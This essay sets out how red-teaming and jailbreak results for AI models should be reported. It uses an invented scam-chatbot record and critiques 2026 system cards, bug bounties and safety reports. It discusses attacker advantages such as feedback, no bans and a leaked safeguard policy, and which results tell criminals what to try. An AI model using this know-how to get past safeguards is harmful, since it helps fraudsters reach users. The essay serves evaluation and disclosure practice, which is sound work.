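From 2028 the Fed will base each bank's capital buffer on the average of its two latest stress tests, to make requirements less volatile. If a bank's capital ratio fell by 1.5 points in one year's test and 3.5 in the next, and dividends added 0.5, its buffer would be 3 percent, rather than the 4 percent based on the latest test alone. The Levy Economics Institute worries about this delay in raising buffers. Averaging would be even worse for AI models, which change much more in a year than banks do. If one model withstood experts for 20 hours and its successor for four, the average of 12 hours would not be accurate for either model.

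### A one-page record

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields. An evaluator completes it for each type of harm and each model, mostly from data the company already holds, before using a clean result as evidence of safety. This table fills in the fields that matter most for a strong attacker and adds six more: the judge, the affordance record, the curve over attempts, the results without some of the advantages, the effort and a review date. All the entries in the table are invented.

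| Field | Entry for the scam chatbot |
|---|---|
| Success criterion and judge | A message that a fraudster could send unchanged; two fraud investigators read each one |
| Trial unit | One goal, with up to 200 attempts |
| Counts | 23 of 60 goals |
| Positive control | The same team broke 18 of 20 old versions that fraudsters had used |
| Success rate against safe systems | Not measured |
| Affordance record | Attached; the main advantages were no bans, feedback and, after three days, the safeguard policy |
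| Curve over attempts | 5 goals within 12 attempts, 14 within 50, 23 within 200 |
| Advantages removed | 2 of 60 goals in the three days without the policy |
| Effort | 160 hours, about 8,800 attempts |
| Review date | 1 March, or sooner if the filter changes or the policy leaks |
| Claim licensed | Breaks under this load; no claim about how it compares with safe chatbots |

The 23 of 60 counts goals, while the 18 of 20 counts chatbots, with a chatbot counted as broken if the team achieved at least one goal against it. Stating the trial unit keeps readers from putting both numbers into the same formula, which would give a meaningless result. Kaur therefore wants the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials given as exact integers in the same unit.

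"Not measured" is a useful entry, because it explains why the last row is so modest.

When a test finds no harm, Kaur says the strength of the claim a company may make depends on the number of independent prompts and the harm rate of concern. Suppose a company gets no harmful output from 520 such prompts. If it is worried that the harm rate is 1 percent rather than 0.5 percent, it may claim that the result shifts the odds towards the lower rate at least tenfold, which takes 458 prompts. If it is worried about a rate of 0.1 percent, even a twofold shift would take 1,386 prompts, so it may claim only an upper bound of one in 174 on the harm rate. Kaur wants the company to print that bound instead of writing that it observed no harmful outputs.

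The report needs a field for the judge because papers often don't define success. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. The cutoff also affects the attack success rate. When a judge scored one set of replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 percent if a score of 3 or more counted as a success, and 1.3 percent if only a 5 did. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's instructions, version and cutoff, and checking the judge against a small sample that people have labelled.

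Companies can evidently fill in the curve when they want to. In late 2025, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had published success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks of 4.7 percent at one attempt, 33.6 percent at ten and 63 percent at 100. The comparison listed the rate at 100 attempts as "Not published" for every OpenAI model it covered. (OpenAI has since used repeated attempts in at least one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra.)

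The review date is the field people are most likely to leave blank, because they don't like to say that their evidence will go out of date. The entry should also name the events that would bring the review forward, since a leak could make the result obsolete well before the review date.

### Three reports from late 2026

Published reports still fall well short of such a record. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from frontier AI developers, Kaur found only one measured outcome with an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the nine reported how strongly the outcomes were correlated. At least one, the safety report for Claude 2, dates from 2023, so the review may be a little unfair to current practice.

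In the executive summary of the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That wording is good because it reports a search and names the severity that the search was for. But the summary doesn't give the number of attempts or hours, so someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the search was long or short. Anthropic deserves credit for also acknowledging there that the closely related Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it should give a figure instead of "somewhat".

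OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, is stronger on affordances because it describes what the testers could see and how much compute one part of the automated attacks used. The claims at the front are much vaguer. OpenAI calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on retests with jailbreaks from earlier periods and partly on new rounds of automated attacks. The results of the two should be reported separately, because a model may do well on the retests simply by having learned the old jailbreaks.

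OpenAI did give figures for one such comparison in a separate account of how it prepared Astra for release. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59 percent for Sol, so Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as often. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests alongside these figures. If there were 200, the 95 percent confidence interval for Astra would run from about 87 to 95 percent, which is precise enough to show an improvement over Sol but not to establish Astra's refusal rate to the nearest percentage point. Wan and colleagues also point out that a failure to refuse isn't always a harmful answer, since a model can comply with a request and produce something useless.

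The AI Security Institute's report on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, comes closest to including everything on the list. It gives the trial unit (a run), exact counts and the conditions, including the set-up mistake, but it has no results yet with the advantage from that mistake removed. It also contains something like a positive control, perhaps by accident. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the network could have meant that the network was impossible to beat or that the tools were broken. The two Astra models' successes make those explanations much less likely, so Sol's failure is now better evidence about Sol's ability.

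### How a pass became an assurance

Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a result can become separated from the conditions of its test. According to SC Media, the system card described a public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. A security firm, 10a Labs, spent 20 hours trying and failing to make ransomware with Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when Fable's safeguards block a request.

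These are good disclosures, and anyone could have drawn a sensible forecast from them. Two narrow jailbreaks in 1,000 hours is one per 500 hours. If outsiders were as productive and spent 5,000 hours on the released model, they would find about ten. For universal jailbreaks, none in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to three per 1,000 hours, at 95 percent confidence. (The effort may also have been thinner than it looks, because 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours leaves 36 seconds for each.)

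The conditions disappeared in stages:

- On 9 June, in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company announced a model that it had "made safe for general use".
- SecurityWeek reported the 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, and added that outside testers had found no critical bypass either, "underscoring the robustness of the safeguards".
- On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card. A narrow jailbreak had prompted the directive.

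The testers were mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, but they had already twice found the narrow kind that caused the trouble. The published counts therefore showed that such trouble was quite likely. Nobody had lied, but "robustness" covers both kinds of jailbreak, so a reader of SecurityWeek's article would still have been surprised.

The model returned on 1 July with its new classifier. Poireault (2026) repeats the figure of over 99 percent in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, but the figure covers only one known technique, so readers could easily misread it. By November, Anthropic was describing Fable's safeguards simply as "strong" (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

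Other journalists have made the opposite mistake. Forkast called the risks of GPT-6 Astra "not merely theoretical" because the AI Security Institute had seen it write malicious code, invent identities and plant malware in simulated environments. The simulations support only the claim that the model can do these things.

### What to keep from attackers

A complete report can help attackers. Working attacks are the most obvious danger, and readers don't need them to interpret a result. The row showing results with the testers' advantages removed can also be dangerous. If a company publishes that its testers' success rate fell from 90 to 15 percent when they lost access to the filter's verdicts, criminals learn that they should try to steal that access. The curve of success rate over attempts reveals less, but attackers can still learn from it whether it's worth continuing to try.

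Companies can respond by releasing different parts of the record to different people. The public would get the claim, the counts, the effort, the curve and the types of advantage. A government institute or outside reviewer would also get the logs, the testers' instructions and the results with each advantage removed. Only the company and whoever has to fix the flaw would have the working attacks. Parts of this system exist. OpenAI gives the UK institute privileged access as part of a continuing collaboration, and the public version of Anthropic's August risk report contains redactions and a section about their scope.

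A weakness of tiered release is that companies choose what to withhold and have an interest in the choice. Jurkovic and colleagues, who saw the unredacted report, thought less of Anthropic's monitoring because of examples that the public couldn't see. Without their review, the public version would have left readers too confident, and nobody outside the company would have known. An outside reviewer should therefore state whether the withheld material would make a reader more or less worried, and about which claim, since this takes only a sentence and would tell attackers almost nothing useful.

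Some secrecy can also be temporary. Once the company has fixed a flaw and replaced the old version everywhere, it can usually publish the details of the attack. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the company can never replace every copy.

### Questions for an outside reader

Suppose a newspaper reports the invented test under the headline "Chatbot helps scammers 38 percent of the time, experts find". A reader with the one-page record could check the headline like this.

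1. **What does the percentage count?** It is 23 of 60 goals, with up to 200 attempts at each. Only about one attempt in 380 succeeded, so "38 percent of the time" is wrong whatever else is true.
2. **What did the attackers have?** They were professionals with feedback on every attempt, and nobody could ban them. After three days they also had the company's confidential safeguard policy.
3. **What could they do with less?** They achieved 2 goals in the three days before they saw the policy. Over the whole week, they achieved 5 within 12 attempts, which is about what a fraud crew gets from one account. But a determined crew can buy more accounts.
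4. **How does the same team do against other chatbots?** It broke 18 of 20 that were known to be weak. It tried none that were known to be safe, so the result doesn't show that this chatbot is worse than its rivals.
5. **Did anyone measure how many scammers will try?** No, so the headline can't be a forecast.
6. **Is the result still current?** It is until 1 March, unless the filter has changed or the policy has leaked.

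The newspaper could then have written: "Four professionals got a chatbot to write 23 of 60 kinds of scam message in a week. They had up to 200 attempts at each kind and no risk of a ban. They managed 21 of the 23 after the company showed them its confidential safeguard policy. The test did not measure how many criminals would succeed." For a headline limited to ten words, "Experts shown chatbot's secret rules got it to write scams" would do.
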